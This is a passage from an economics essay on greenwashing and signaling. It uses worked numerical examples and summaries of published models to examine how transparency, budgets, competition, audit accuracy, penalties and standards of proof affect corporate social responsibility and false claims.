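One might object that sensible buyers should reward good deeds regardless of motive. Wu and colleagues extended the model to allow for this by having buyers also pay r for each unit of good they expect the company to produce, whether they see or infer it.

When r = 0.1, a company whose type everyone knows would now invest 0.1 in each visible activity if it is profit-driven and 0.9 if it is responsible. Neither would change its hidden investment, because buyers wouldn't see the change. But buyers expect a responsible company to invest 0.8 in each hidden activity and a profit-driven one to invest nothing, so being thought responsible brings in an extra 0.08 per hidden activity, on top of the original reward.

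Buyers who care only about a firm's actions therefore still pay for its apparent motive, because that is their best clue to the actions they can't observe. This makes imitation more attractive. The visible share at which pooling ends rises from about 0.15 to 0.21, and the share at which over-investment ends rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The three outcomes come in the same order as before, and greater transparency can still lower welfare.

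In this version, transparency also helps by shrinking the reward for seeming responsible, because outsiders who see more of the work have less to infer. If buyers could see every activity and didn't care about motives for their own sake, a good reputation would earn a company nothing beyond what its visible conduct had already earned.

### A limited budget

So far, the responsible company could pay for extra visible work without cutting anything else. Now suppose its total spending can't exceed a budget B. To isolate the effect of this limit, we assume outsiders see 60% of activities, which is enough for the companies to separate without over-investment when money is plentiful.

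A responsible company with a limited budget B would like to spread its money evenly across activities, because the first units of each are the cheapest. An even split puts 0.6B into visible activities. Visible spending must be at least 0.16 to deter an imitator, so an even split works only if the budget is at least 0.267. With a smaller budget, the company has to move money from hidden activities to visible ones to keep visible spending at 0.16.

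| Budget | Visible investment, responsible | Hidden investment, responsible | Visible investment, profit-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 or more | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

At a budget of 0.18, a sincere company invests less than half as much in each hidden activity as in each visible one. An outsider who discovered this might call the company a greenwasher, even though it cut the hidden work to show that it isn't one. A gap between visible and hidden effort is therefore weak evidence of insincerity when money is tight, though in this model a complete absence of hidden effort would be much stronger evidence.

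Below about 0.177, the responsible company prefers to pool and returns to an even split. Below 0.16, it has to pool, because the reward would make copying worthwhile for a profit-driven company even if the responsible company spent its entire budget on visible activities. Small companies in an industry with a large reputation reward could be in this position however much they care.

These figures also show why a larger budget can make things worse. When the budget rises from 0.17 to 0.18, the responsible company has just enough money to separate itself from the profit-driven one. It moves money from hidden to visible work, and the profit-driven company stops copying. The average amount of good falls from 0.54 to 0.45 units, and welfare, which subtracts the cost, falls from 0.38 to 0.31. Unlike the loss from greater transparency, this loss would also bother a campaign group, because less good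 is done.

For some budgets, neither a fully separating nor a fully pooling equilibrium exists. Wu and colleagues found that this can happen when very few companies are responsible. The responsible company can't afford to separate fully, but if every profit-driven company copied it, its reward would be too small to justify distorting its spending. Only hybrid equilibria remain, in which some profit-driven companies copy and others don't.

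Stronger buyers can have a similar effect to a bigger budget. If buyers bargain the price down and keep a share of the premium, the company gains less from its reputation, so copying becomes less attractive. At α = 0.1, the profit-driven company copies as long as buyers keep less than about 35% of the premium. Above that share, the responsible company over-invests to separate, and it can return to its usual 0.8 only when buyers keep 80%. Buyers always gain from more bargaining power, but total welfare falls when their share passes about 35%, for the same reasons as before.

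### Copying the advertising instead

*Greenwashing Under Competition* extends the approach to a responsible company and a profit-driven one that compete for the same socially minded buyers. The profit-driven company can imitate the responsible one by investing in visible activities or by paying to advertise itself as responsible. Buyers judge both companies by their visible activities and their advertising.

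The distinction matters for the argument that imitation does some good. In the example with α = 0.1, copying the visible work costs 0.032 and produces 0.08 units of good. If an advertising campaign costing 0.02 were equally convincing, the profit-driven company would choose that cosmetic measure instead and produce no good. The responsible company would still do some good for its own sake.

Varying how strongly advertising influences buyers produces the same three outcomes as varying transparency. When the influence is high, the profit-driven company greenwashes. When it is moderate, the responsible company over-invests to prevent greenwashing, and when it is low, the two companies separate without extra effort. This is roughly what one would expect if influential advertising makes a good reputation more profitable or easier to fake.

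When transparency is high, however, *Greenwashing Under Competition* finds that more influential advertising can increase both responsibility activity and social welfare, though buyers still lose from the deception. As imitation becomes more tempting, the responsible company can respond by doing more real work, since much of it is visible, and the profit-driven company may have to invest in visible work itself to keep up.

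Competition has its clearest effect when transparency is low and the profit-driven company has a strong preference for greenwashing. Under these conditions, greenwashing persists if competition is weak, but intense competition leads the responsible company to over-invest and drive the imitator out. This may be because a company that buyers can't distinguish from its rival loses sales in a crowded market as well as part of its premium, so it has more reason to pay to distinguish itself. The single company in Wu and colleagues' model has no rival to lose customers to.

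Boffa, De Bortoli and Nicolodi (*Green and guilty*, 2026) reach a different conclusion about competition because they drop the assumption that buyers reason correctly. In their model, each company chooses its real environmental quality η, rather than having a hidden type, and sends a message m that can overstate it. The exaggeration m − η is costly. Buyers perceive a quality of (1 − s)m + sη, where s measures how discerning they are. They believe whatever the company claims at s = 0 and see its true quality at s = 1.

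In equilibrium, exaggeration equals (1 − s) times η times the ratio of the cost coefficient for real quality to the one for exaggeration. Companies that do more therefore also exaggerate more. Both kinds of spending attract customers, and neither cost depends on how much the company sells, so extra sales make both more worthwhile. Fooling customers increases sales, which makes it profitable to improve the real product.

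The company then reduces both exaggeration and real investment as buyers become more discerning. In one example, a monopolist sells unrelated products, the cost coefficients for quality and exaggeration are both 0.7, and the remaining parameters are 1. Its real quality is 1.25 if buyers believe everything, 0.65 if s is one half, and 0.56 if they can't be fooled. The credulous buyers get more than twice as much real quality as those who can't be fooled, although the company claims to offer them 2.5. Boffa and colleagues suggest combining measures against greenwashing with minimum quality standards, so that real investment doesn't fall along with exaggeration.

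Competition between companies selling similar products increases both real investment and exaggeration in this model, most of all when they compete on price. In *Greenwashing Under Competition*, intense competition can instead end greenwashing. The results differ because the models assume different buyer responses to suspicious claims. If buyers reason about companies' motives, a responsible company can gain by exposing an imitator. If buyers believe part of every claim, every company gains by exaggerating, and competition strengthens that incentive. I expect real markets to contain both kinds of buyer, so the effect of competition would depend on the mix.

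### Tolerating imitation for a while

The models above describe companies that settle into an equilibrium and stay there. Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn offer a dynamic argument for tolerating imitators (summarized in University of Lausanne, 2016). In their mathematical model, a company can ignore a responsible practice, adopt it for show ("ceremonially") or adopt it substantively. Whether outsiders can tell real adoption from show can change over time. The researchers compared four sequences of opacity and transparency and found that, under certain conditions, opacity followed by transparency leads to the most substantive adoption.

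Ceremonial adoption can lead to real adoption across an industry only if companies rarely go straight from doing nothing to real adoption, and those that have started find it hard to turn back. The first condition often holds for multinationals, because real adoption is slow and expensive for them. Under these conditions, a period of opacity draws many companies into ceremonial adoption. The few that have adopted in earnest become frustrated that nobody can tell them apart from the rest, so they push for industry-wide transparency, which forces the others to catch up.

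Some invented rates show how a period without transparency could increase substantive adoption. Suppose that under full transparency, 2% of the remaining companies adopt a practice substantively each year and none adopt it ceremonially. After ten years, about 18% have the real practice. Now suppose that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of adoption apart for five years, and 30% of the remaining companies adopt ceremonially each year, so that 83% have done so by the end of that period. If outsiders can then see the difference and a fifth of the remaining ceremonial adopters convert each year, about 56% of all companies have the real practice after ten years, not counting any that adopted it directly.

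The result depends heavily on the assumption that companies don't cut visible investment once they have made it. In Wu and colleagues' model, the profit-driven company cuts its visible investment to zero as soon as greater transparency makes copying unprofitable, because it has no staff, contracts or habits that would make stopping difficult. Which model fits better will vary by practice. A coffee company that has built a system for tracing its beans to individual farms may keep using it after the publicity value has gone, but one that pays a yearly premium can stop paying.

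## How accurate must observers be?

In Wu and colleagues' model, outsiders see some activities perfectly and others not at all. Most real checks are somewhere in between. An auditor who visits a coffee mill may miss the pipe that carries wastewater to the river, or may blame the mill for pollution from farther upstream. Such mistakes matter most when imitation is cheap. In the earlier example, a cosmetic program cost the company k = 5, while a real one had a net cost C of 60 if the company was responsible.

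### Two thresholds

A check has a detection rate p, the chance that it catches a cosmetic program, and a false-alarm rate f, the chance that it fails a real one. Suppose a company collects a reward R of 100 if its program passes and nothing if it fails, with no further penalty.

A cosmetic program then brings in (1 − p)R on average and costs k. It stops paying when

p ≥ (R − k)/R = (100 − 5)/100 = 0.95.

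A real program brings in (1 − f)R and costs the responsible company C, so that company stays in only while

f ≤ (R − C)/R = (100 − 60)/100 = 0.40.

The responsible company could also prefer the cosmetic program. It prefers the real program if p − f is at least (C − k)/R, or 0.55, which is true of any check that meets both thresholds.

A check can therefore fail two in five real programs without driving the responsible company away, but it has to catch 19 in 20 fakes. Detection has to be this good because a fake costs only 5 and can win 100, so an imitator profits on average if it escapes more than one time in 20. A larger reward makes imitators harder to deter, though it also makes the responsible company more tolerant of false alarms.

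| Circumstances | Detection rate needed | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (R = 100, k = 5) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Reward doubles to 200 | 0.975 | 0.70 |
| Reward falls to 70 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Imitation costs 50 instead of 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The detection rate also depends on how often auditors inspect companies. An auditor who never makes a mistake but inspects only half of all companies has a detection rate, p, of 0.5. Making imitation more expensive may be easier than inspecting nearly every company. If a certifier requires equipment that would cost an imitator 50, catching half of the fakes is enough. A penalty for failing would also lower the detection rate needed.

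### Checks too weak to stop imitation

A check that falls below the 0.95 threshold can still be useful. Suppose p is 0.8, there are no false alarms, and half of companies are responsible. Observers assume that a company without a program is profit-driven. If every responsible company has a real program and every profit-driven company has a cosmetic one, then out of 100 companies, 50 responsible ones and 10 profit-driven ones pass. A company that passes has an 83% chance of being responsible, so it collects 83.

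The imitator still makes money, because a one-in-five chance of 83 is worth about 17 and the program costs 5. But the responsible company now nets 23 from the real program and only 12 from the cosmetic one, so it pays for the real one. With these numbers, real investment becomes possible at a detection rate of about 0.71, well below the rate at which imitation stops. That may satisfy someone who cares about the coffee growers, but it won't satisfy a customer who wants to know which company to trust.

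If the check's accuracy is below 0.71, the responsible company switches to the cosmetic program. Both types of company then fail the check equally often, so it reveals nothing about their motives. A moderately accurate check above that level makes real investment possible but doesn't guarantee it. If observers expect every program to be cosmetic, they learn nothing about a company's motives from a failure, and a company that invests for real gets no extra credit, so the responsible company may still choose the cosmetic program.

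Calveras and Ganuza (2014), in *Building a reputation as a socially responsible firm*, found a similar pattern in a model where buyers care about what a company does rather than why. A firm chooses between a clean technology and a dirty one. Buyers see a single public signal, which stands for everything they hear from the media, campaigners and the firm. The signal is always good for a clean firm and is bad with probability p for a dirty one. Some firms can be clean at no cost and always are, others can never be clean, and the rest are strategic and choose whichever technology is more profitable.

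Suppose half of firms are strategic, a quarter are always clean, and a quarter are always dirty. A firm known to be clean earns 100, and the clean technology costs a strategic firm 60. The gain from investing, before that cost, is p times the value of a good signal, which depends on what buyers expect strategic firms to do.

| Detection rate | Gain if buyers expect investment | Gain if buyers don't expect it | Difference |
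|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.50 | 42.9 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| 0.80 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.95 | 93.4 | 82.6 | 10.8 |

A strategic firm invests if the gain exceeds 60. It never invests at detection rates below 0.67 and always invests at rates above 0.86. Between those rates, it invests if buyers expect it to and doesn't if they expect it not to, so either expectation proves correct. Calveras and Ganuza conclude that more accurate information makes responsible conduct more likely. They cite research in which companies were more responsive to environmental concerns where more people read newspapers.

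### More signals

*Multiple Signals in a Corporate Socially Responsible Equilibrium* (Navelski and Munoz-Garcia, 2022) replaces the good-or-bad signal with a scale of many possible signals. A news report, for example, might describe how much a firm spent and how its technology compares with others. A clean firm always gets the best signal on the scale, while a dirty firm can get any of them. If a dirty firm is equally likely to get each of N signals, it looks clean one time in N, so a scale with 20 signals has a detection rate of 0.95. Adding signals helps observers only if it makes a dirty firm less likely to get the best one.

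Navelski and Munoz-Garcia report that as signals become more numerous or reliable, the incentive to invest first rises and then falls, so there is an ideal number of signals. This interpretation of their model seems mistaken. The gain from investing keeps rising with the detection rate, whether or not buyers expect investment. The difference between the gain when buyers expect investment and the gain when they don't, shown in the last column of the table, is what rises and then falls. It shrinks at high detection rates because buyers' expectations matter less when the evidence is good.

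Adding separate checks catches more fakes, but it also fails more real programs. If a company has to pass five independent checks that each catch half of the fakes, together they catch 97% of them. But if each check wrongly fails one real program in ten, 41% of real programs will fail at least one, which is just over the limit of 40%. The checks may also not be independent, since five auditors who all rely on the company's own records may miss the same thing.

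### Why a company may blur the evidence and regret it

A dirty firm wants a lower detection rate and may be able to get one by advertising or lobbying the media. Calveras and Ganuza assume that this manipulation is free. With the numbers above and a detection rate of 0.9, a strategic firm invests and nets 37 if manipulation is impossible. If dirty firms can reduce the rate to 0.6, a good signal is less convincing because buyers know that dirty firms manipulate the news, and being clean no longer covers its cost. The strategic firm then becomes dirty, manipulates the news like the others, and nets 18.

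The strategic firm would therefore be better off if it could not manipulate. When manipulation is possible, the profit of the firm that can never be clean rises from 10 to 18. The profit of the firm that is always clean falls from 97 to 45 because its good news is worth less, even though it has done nothing wrong.

Calveras and Ganuza suggest that this is one reason companies form partnerships with independent campaign groups, as Starbucks did with Conservation International and Chiquita with the Rainforest Alliance. The partner's reputation lends credibility to the company's promise not to tamper with the evidence. But if such a promise costs nothing, every type of firm makes it, since refusing would look like an admission. Outsiders then learn nothing from the promise and benefit only from the clearer evidence that follows.

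A company might also try to prove itself by volunteering for a harder test. Figueroa and Guadalupi (2023) modeled this choice in *Signaling through Tests*. A more informative test hurts the better type less, since that type fails less often. Single-crossing still does not hold everywhere, because the favorable belief earned by choosing a hard test can help the worse type more than the better one.

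In *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ganuza and Calveras (2016) presented a later version of their model in which several firms can become responsible and compete with one another. They found that more transparent markets have more responsible firms, and that when competition is tougher, more transparency is needed to sustain a given number of responsible firms.

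### Does a good check encourage signaling or replace it?

In the models so far, the check is almost the only evidence. Companies often send a costly signal too, and economists disagree about how the signal and the check interact.

Mahenc and Volle find that even a poor auditor can make a high price a credible signal that a product is green. In one of their examples, a green product costs 1 more to make than an ordinary one, and the keenest buyer would pay 3 more for it. The green company would like to charge 2 more. Without an auditor, a maker of ordinary products would charge the same and pass them off as green. The imitator has nothing to lose, so the green company can deter it only by raising the premium to 3, where nobody buys. Companies expect this, so none goes green in order to signal that it has.

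Suppose an auditor has a one-third chance of discovering the truth, and buyers mark down an imitator's product by a third. The keenest buyer will then pay a premium of only 2 for it, so the imitator finds no customers at the green company's preferred price. If the auditor's chance is one fifth, the green company has to charge a premium of 2.40, and its profit falls by about 16%. Companies in this model choose whether to go green. With an auditor, there are two equilibria in which one company goes green and the other doesn't, and a third in which each goes green with the same probability.

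Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their version of Spence's job market, employers see both a worker's education and a grade, which is an imperfect indication of ability. If the grade is informative enough compared with the difference in the two types' signaling costs, separating equilibria no longer pass the usual tests of whether beliefs are sensible. When most workers are able, everyone chooses the same education. Otherwise, only some of the less able imitate the able.

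The responsible company that separated itself by spending 100 on a program nobody could fake shows why. Its net cost was 60, so it kept 40. Spending 95 instead would reduce its net cost to 57, and it would gain if observers remained more than 97% sure that it was responsible. A profit-driven company, which earns nothing in this equilibrium, would gain by spending 95 if observers were more than 95% sure that it was responsible. Because the profit-driven company needs less trust to gain, observers should suspect that a company spending 95 is profit-driven, and the responsible company does better to spend the full 100.

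Adding a rating that is bad for 90% of profit-driven companies and 10% of responsible ones changes these incentives. A responsible company will probably get a good rating, which would remove most remaining doubt, so it would risk the cut if observers were 96% sure it was responsible before seeing the rating. An imitator will probably get a bad rating, which magnifies even a slight doubt, so it would need observers to be more than 99% sure. Observers should now conclude that a company spending 95 is responsible, so the separating equilibrium no longer holds.

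*Informative tests in signaling environments* (Weksler and Zik, 2022) describes what replaces it when the signal costs both types the same. With the rating above and one responsible company in five, responsible companies spend 18, and a quarter of the profit-driven ones copy them. Observers consider a company that spends 18 equally likely to be either type. After seeing its rating, they put the probability that it is responsible at either 90% or 10%. A responsible company nets 64 on average, whereas without a rating, burning money would have left it with nothing. If more than half of companies are responsible, none of them spend anything and observers rely entirely on the rating.

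### What the disagreement turns on

The two models differ in how observers treat a bad report about a company whose signal has already convinced them. Mahenc and Volle's buyers average what they infer from the price with what the auditor finds, so they mark down an imitator even when its price has persuaded them that it is green. Daley and Green's employers use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If education has already convinced them that a worker is able, and able workers sometimes get bad grades, they attribute a bad grade to bad luck and ignore it, so the grade can't deter an imitator. According to a Kellogg Insight article on Daley and Green's work, earlier signaling models let employers ignore grades because education had already convinced them.

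Another explanation for the difference, from Mahenc and Volle, is that a student's grades depend on the student's education, whereas the auditor in their model works independently of the price. Independence can't be the whole explanation, because the test in Weksler and Zik's model also depends only on the company's type, not on what it spends, yet it can either support or destroy separation.

In Weksler and Zik's model, the outcome depends on which mistakes the test makes. If a pass-or-fail test never fails a responsible company, responsible and profit-driven companies separate completely, even if the test is barely informative. Observers can't excuse a failure as bad luck, so an imitator loses the whole reward when the test catches it. The responsible company must spend (1 − p)R to deter imitators. This restates the detection threshold from the running example, where a program that costs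 5 to imitate deters imitators when p is 0.95. If the test instead never passes a profit-driven company but sometimes fails a responsible one, nobody signals.

Mahenc and Volle's averaging also explains why their auditor can be so inaccurate and still deter imitation. Every buyer values the imitator's product a third less, so the imitator has no customers. If the auditor instead exposed the imitator completely one time in three and found nothing otherwise, the imitator would still sell its product two times in three. Since imitation costs nothing, only a perfect auditor would then deter it.

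In Mahenc and Volle's model, as in Daley and Green's, a better auditor makes a green company more tempted not to signal, because the company can earn more without doing so. In Mahenc and Volle's example, if the auditor's accuracy is between about 0.19 and 0.375, separation is possible no matter how likely the rival is to cheat. Outside that range, separation is possible only if cheating is sufficiently unlikely.

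### Who sees the failures?

The threshold of 0.95 is based on the assumption that a company loses the whole reward if it fails the check. Observers who use Bayes' rule won't always take away all of it. Suppose that half of companies are responsible, all companies have programs, and the check catches every cosmetic program but also fails one real program in ten. Of every 55 companies that fail, five are responsible, so a failed company still collects a reward of 9. An imitator that pays 5 for its program profits even though it is certain to fail, so no detection rate can deter it.

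One remedy is to publish only the passes. If observers can't see a company's program and know only whether it has a label, they can't distinguish a company that failed from one that never applied, so failing earns an imitator no more than not applying. With the same false-alarm rate, a detection rate of about 0.945 is then enough to keep imitators out. However, the highest false-alarm rate that responsible companies will tolerate falls from 0.40 to 0.25, because companies without the label now also collect a small reward, since any of them might be a responsible company that failed because of a false alarm.

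A less informative audit can leave observers better informed, because companies may then spend money to reveal their type. Weksler and Zik prove this with a case like the following. An audit fails half of the profit-driven companies and passes everyone else. The responsible company spends 50 to set itself apart, and observers learn every company's type. The auditor then adds a distinction, which goes to 70% of responsible companies and no profit-driven ones. Responsible companies now count on the distinction and stop spending. Observers end up less well informed, because an ordinary pass could belong to either type. The responsible company prefers the new system, netting 81 on average instead of 50 if half of companies are responsible.

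Real observers may not follow Bayes' rule closely enough for such fine distinctions to matter. *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* (Pu, Abel and Carpenter, 2026) reports an experiment in which hiring managers gave an A more credit than the theory predicts, even though everyone knew about the inflation. If customers treat labels the same way, a certifier that passes nearly everyone could still give the companies it certifies a valuable reputation.

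### Observers with different skills

A specialist investor can judge a company better than most of its customers can. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models this difference in a job market where some employers assess applicants better than others. Each employer can hire only one worker, so the experts can't hire everyone.

Suppose first that employers sometimes mistake less able workers for able ones but never the reverse. Some able workers then skip education and work for experts, at a wage that leaves them no worse off than if they had signaled. In the running example, a responsible company that separates by spending 100 keeps 40, so an expert can attract it without a program by offering a reward of 40. Profit-driven companies want that reward too, and the expert breaks even only if at least 40% of the companies it accepts are responsible. If one company in five is responsible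 and all the responsible ones skip the program, the expert must screen out 62.5% of the profit-driven ones. If only a quarter of the responsible companies skip it, the expert must screen out about 91% of the profit-driven ones.

Expertise therefore becomes more useful as more good companies rely on it, and more companies rely on it when more observers can use it. This can produce several equilibria, including one in which every good type signals and expertise goes unused. Kurlat and Scheuer show that everyone prefers the equilibria with less signaling, but that result assumes signaling is pure waste, so it doesn't apply to responsibility spending.

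The results change if employers never mistake less able workers for able ones but sometimes fail to recognize able ones. The able workers who are easiest to recognize skip education and receive full pay. Those in between also skip it but accept lower pay, and those who are hardest to recognize get an education. By the same logic, a small cooperative that outsiders find hard to assess may need a certificate more than a famous cooperative that is no more responsible.

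With more than two types, the best may signal less than the merely good, which economists call countersignaling. *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) gives the example of a worker who faces a test that better workers are more likely to pass. The best workers have little reason to signal, because the test will probably reveal their quality anyway. Chen and colleagues show that in such markets, the amount of signaling can rise with quality up to a point and then fall, so that a very good type and a less good one choose the same amount. An observer who sees modest spending can't tell which of the two types chose it.

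Car warranties may be an example. According to Kellogg Insight, Hyundai offered a much better warranty than Honda even though reviewers rated the two companies' latest models about equally reliable. Honda had many years of good ratings, so it had less need to prove itself.

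## How large must penalties be, and can they be too large?

So far, a company that failed a check has lost its reward and nothing else. In practice a regulator may also fine it, customers may sue, or a certifier may bar it from reapplying. Let F be this extra loss. An imitator now collects R when its cosmetic program passes and pays F when it fails, so on average it gets (1 − p)R − pF − k. Copying stops paying when

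p ≥ (R − k)/(R + F).

The responsible company pays the same penalty whenever the check wrongly fails its real program. It gets (1 − f)R − fF − C on average and stays in only while

f ≤ (R − C)/(R + F).

The table uses the same numbers as before, with R = 100, k = 5 and C = 60.

| Penalty F | Detection rate needed | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.475 | 0.20 |
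| 900 | 0.095 | 0.04 |

A heavy penalty can therefore replace most of the detection. At a penalty of 900, a regulator needs to catch only about one fake in ten, so it can inspect much less. But suppose its check wrongly fails one real program in ten. Responsible companies would tolerate that error rate at a penalty of 100, but at 900 it costs each of them 60 on average, and they all leave.

Dividing one condition by the other removes F, so no penalty can work unless the check catches fakes at least 95/40, or about 2.4, times as often as it fails real programs. Suppose it catches half of the fakes and fails a quarter of the real programs. Imitators then give up only if the penalty is at least 90, but responsible companies leave once it exceeds 60, so no penalty separates them. If the check instead fails only a tenth of the real programs, any penalty between 90 and 300 works. The responsible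 company's expected gain falls from 21 at a penalty of 90 to zero at 300. A regulator unsure of the reputation's value therefore has some reason to set the penalty above the minimum, but not far above it.

Companies also can't pay more than they have. If the most a company could lose is 150, the check has to catch at least 38% of fakes, however large the official fine is.

A fine can also deter imitators even when observers excuse every failure as bad luck, which detection alone can't do. If a company that fails keeps its full reward of 100, imitators give up when their expected fine, pF, is at least 95, and responsible companies stay while theirs, fF, is at most 40. A fine of 100 therefore gives the original thresholds of 0.95 for p and 0.40 for f.

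### How much proof to require

A regulator can usually catch more fakes by accepting weaker evidence, but it will also raise more false alarms. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models this choice for sellers who give advice. A seller can exaggerate how well a product will suit buyers and can also make the advice vague. An authority then samples customers, estimates the average exaggeration, and fines the seller if the estimate is too large to be explained by chance. With a lower standard of proof, the authority discourages exaggeration but fines more honest sellers. Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that the best standard is higher when more sellers are honest, and lower when more buyers believe whatever they hear.

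In that model, the authority chooses the standard of proof and how many customers to sample. The regulator in the running example can also choose the penalty. Suppose its evidence is a noisy measurement on which cosmetic programs score on average two standard errors worse than real ones.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Penalties that separate | Responsible company's gain at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
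| 0.20 | 0.88 | 8 to 100 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 24 to 300 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 49 to 700 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 155 to 3,900 | 37 |

The responsible company does best in the last row, where the regulator demands the most proof, catches the fewest fakes and punishes them hardest. So heavy penalties are much easier to defend when they come with a high standard of proof.

An imitator may respond by making the evidence vaguer. Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that lies and vagueness go together, because a seller who exaggerates more has more to hide. If vagueness shrinks the gap between cosmetic and real programs to one standard error, the detection rate in the third row falls from 0.64 to 0.26, and the lowest penalty that deters imitators rises from 49 to 266. The regulator could undo this by sampling four times as many customers.

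### Penalties too small to stop every lie

Rhodes and Wilson (2017) worked out in *False Advertising* what happens when the penalty is too small to deter everyone. In their model, a single seller knows whether its product's quality is high or low, and can claim high quality for free. Buyers decide whether to buy before the regulator checks the claim. The regulator never punishes a true claim, so the seller cares only about the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine.

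The running example gives similar results. Suppose half the companies already have real programs, and the others can pass off a cosmetic program as real at a cost of 5. Observers reward each claim before anyone checks it, in proportion to the probability that it is true.

| Expected penalty, pF | Profit-driven companies that lie | Claims that are true | Reward for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or less | 100% | 50% | 50 |
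| 55 | 67% | 60% | 60 |
| 70 | 33% | 75% | 75 |
| 85 | 11% | 90% | 90 |
| 95 or more | 0% | 100% | 100 |

When the expected penalty for lying is small, every company makes the claim, so observers learn nothing from it. When the penalty is large, only companies for which the claim is true make it, which is called full separation. In between, some profit-driven companies lie and others don't, so observers partly believe the claim. This is called a hybrid equilibrium.

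When a tougher penalty deters some lies, the remaining ones are more credible. In the middle range, lying and staying silent must be equally profitable, because otherwise all profit-driven companies would do one or the other. The reward for a claim must therefore equal the cost of the cosmetic program, which is 5, plus the expected penalty. When the penalty rises, some companies stop lying, which makes claims more credible until the reward has risen by the same amount. If the expected penalty rises from 55 to 85, the amount a deceived person pays for a false claim rises from 60 to 90. But far fewer people are deceived, so the total reward going to liars falls from 2,000 to 500 per 100 companies.

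Rhodes and Wilson also argue that buyers can be better off if the regulator tolerates some lies. They mention the maker of the painkiller Nurofen, which sold four specialized versions at twice the price of its ordinary product although they were effectively identical. The company paid a fine of 6 million Australian dollars for a strategy that had brought in an estimated 45 million, so it would have profited even if it had been certain of being caught. Rhodes and Wilson suggest that such a moderate fine may still have been right, since the pills did no physical harm.

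Their argument depends on how lying changes prices. In one of their examples, quality is 0 or 1.5 with equal probability, and each buyer's personal taste adds between 0 and 1 to what the product is worth. If the penalty stops all lying, the seller charges 1.5 for the good product and 0.5 for the bad one. If half of low-quality sellers lie, buyers are more doubtful, so every seller that claims high quality can charge only 1. Buyers who get the good product save 0.5, while those who are deceived pay 1 for something worth 0.5 to them on average. Buyers as a group gain because only half as many are deceived as get the good product. Their surplus is 30% higher than with no lying and about 6% higher than if every low-quality seller lied. This outcome requires an expected penalty of 0.75, whereas stopping every lie would require 1.25.

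This argument has a serious weakness when applied to responsibility spending, because the money that doubtful buyers save would have paid for the real program. Rhodes and Wilson partly address this in an extension where the seller can pay to upgrade its product. The seller upgrades only if upgrading costs less than the expected penalty, so without a penalty nobody upgrades. In the running example, the real program costs the responsible company 55 more than the cosmetic one, so the expected penalty has to be at least 55. Rhodes and Wilson find that the penalty that is best for buyers is higher when sellers can choose their quality, although some sellers may still lie.

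Another odd result of the extension is that a tougher penalty can increase lying. Suppose claims are free, 10% of companies can upgrade for 40 or less, and 30% can do so for 50 or less. Raising the expected penalty from 40 to 50 triples the share of companies with a real program. It also doubles the share that lie, from 15% to 30%, because half of claims are now true, up from 40%, which makes a claim worth more to a liar. A regulator who judged the policy by the number of false claims would conclude that it had failed.

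The prediction of partial lying in the middle range is less certain than the predictions for the two extremes. Rhodes and Wilson assume that good and bad products cost the same to make and that buyers draw no conclusions from prices. If the good product costs even slightly more to make, its seller can show that it is good by charging a higher price. One common way of choosing among equilibria then predicts full separation in the middle range, with inflated prices and no lies.

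### When honest companies are unsure

A coffee company may believe that its suppliers employ no children without being certain. Corts (2014) studied such companies in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*. Each company knows how likely its product is to be good and can pay to find out for sure, but the regulator can base penalties only on how the product turns out. Corts shows that society may be best off if the companies whose products are more likely to be good make "speculative claims" without finding out. In that case, penalties should be finite, and the regulator should tolerate some false claims.

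Suppose a careful company has a 90% chance of having a clean supply chain and a careless one has a 30% chance. A full investigation costs 50. Buyers reward a company that claims its supply chain is clean with up to 100, in proportion to the probability that the claim is true, and the regulator later exposes every false claim. The careless company stops making the claim once the penalty exceeds about 130. The careful one makes it without investigating until the penalty reaches about 600, and then pays for the investigation. It then spends 50 to remove a 10% chance of a false claim, or 500 for each false claim prevented, which is wasteful unless a false claim does at least that much harm. If no investigation were possible, the careful company would stop making the claim at a penalty of 900, and buyers would lose information that was 90% likely to be correct.

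Regulators can also punish companies for making claims without evidence. *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims* (Corts, 2013) compares a ban on false claims with a requirement to test claims before making them. In this example, the requirement would make much more sense if the investigation cost 5, because preventing each false claim would then cost only 50.

A stricter rule is to allow only certified claims. Garrido, Espínola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia (2020), in *Can mandatory certification promote greenwashing?*, modeled a company that can buy a certificate, make an uncertified claim or say nothing. Certification is the most expensive option, and it costs more if the company's claim is false. An uncertified claim is cheap, but consumers punish the company if they discover it is false. If certification is expensive enough or the punishment is harsh enough, companies with true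 claims act differently from those with false ones, so consumers can tell them apart. If certificates are easy to get or the punishment is mild, both kinds of company may certify, and consumers learn nothing.

Garrido and colleagues find that mandatory certification can leave consumers less informed. The running example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the penalty for false claims already deters imitators, and the responsible company nets 35 after paying for its program and spending 5 to announce it. If the law then requires a certificate costing 45 instead, the company would lose 5, so it gives up the program and the claim. This is most likely to affect small companies, because part of the cost of certification is fixed. For one American label for food without genetically modified ingredients, Garrido and colleagues report a minimum annual fee of about $1,300 and an average wait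 of three to six months.

### Arguments that depend on prices

Some economists go further and argue that buyers can be better off with no penalty at all. In *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers* (2015), Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino consider two competing sellers, one of which has a better product. The buyer knows this but can't tell which seller it is.

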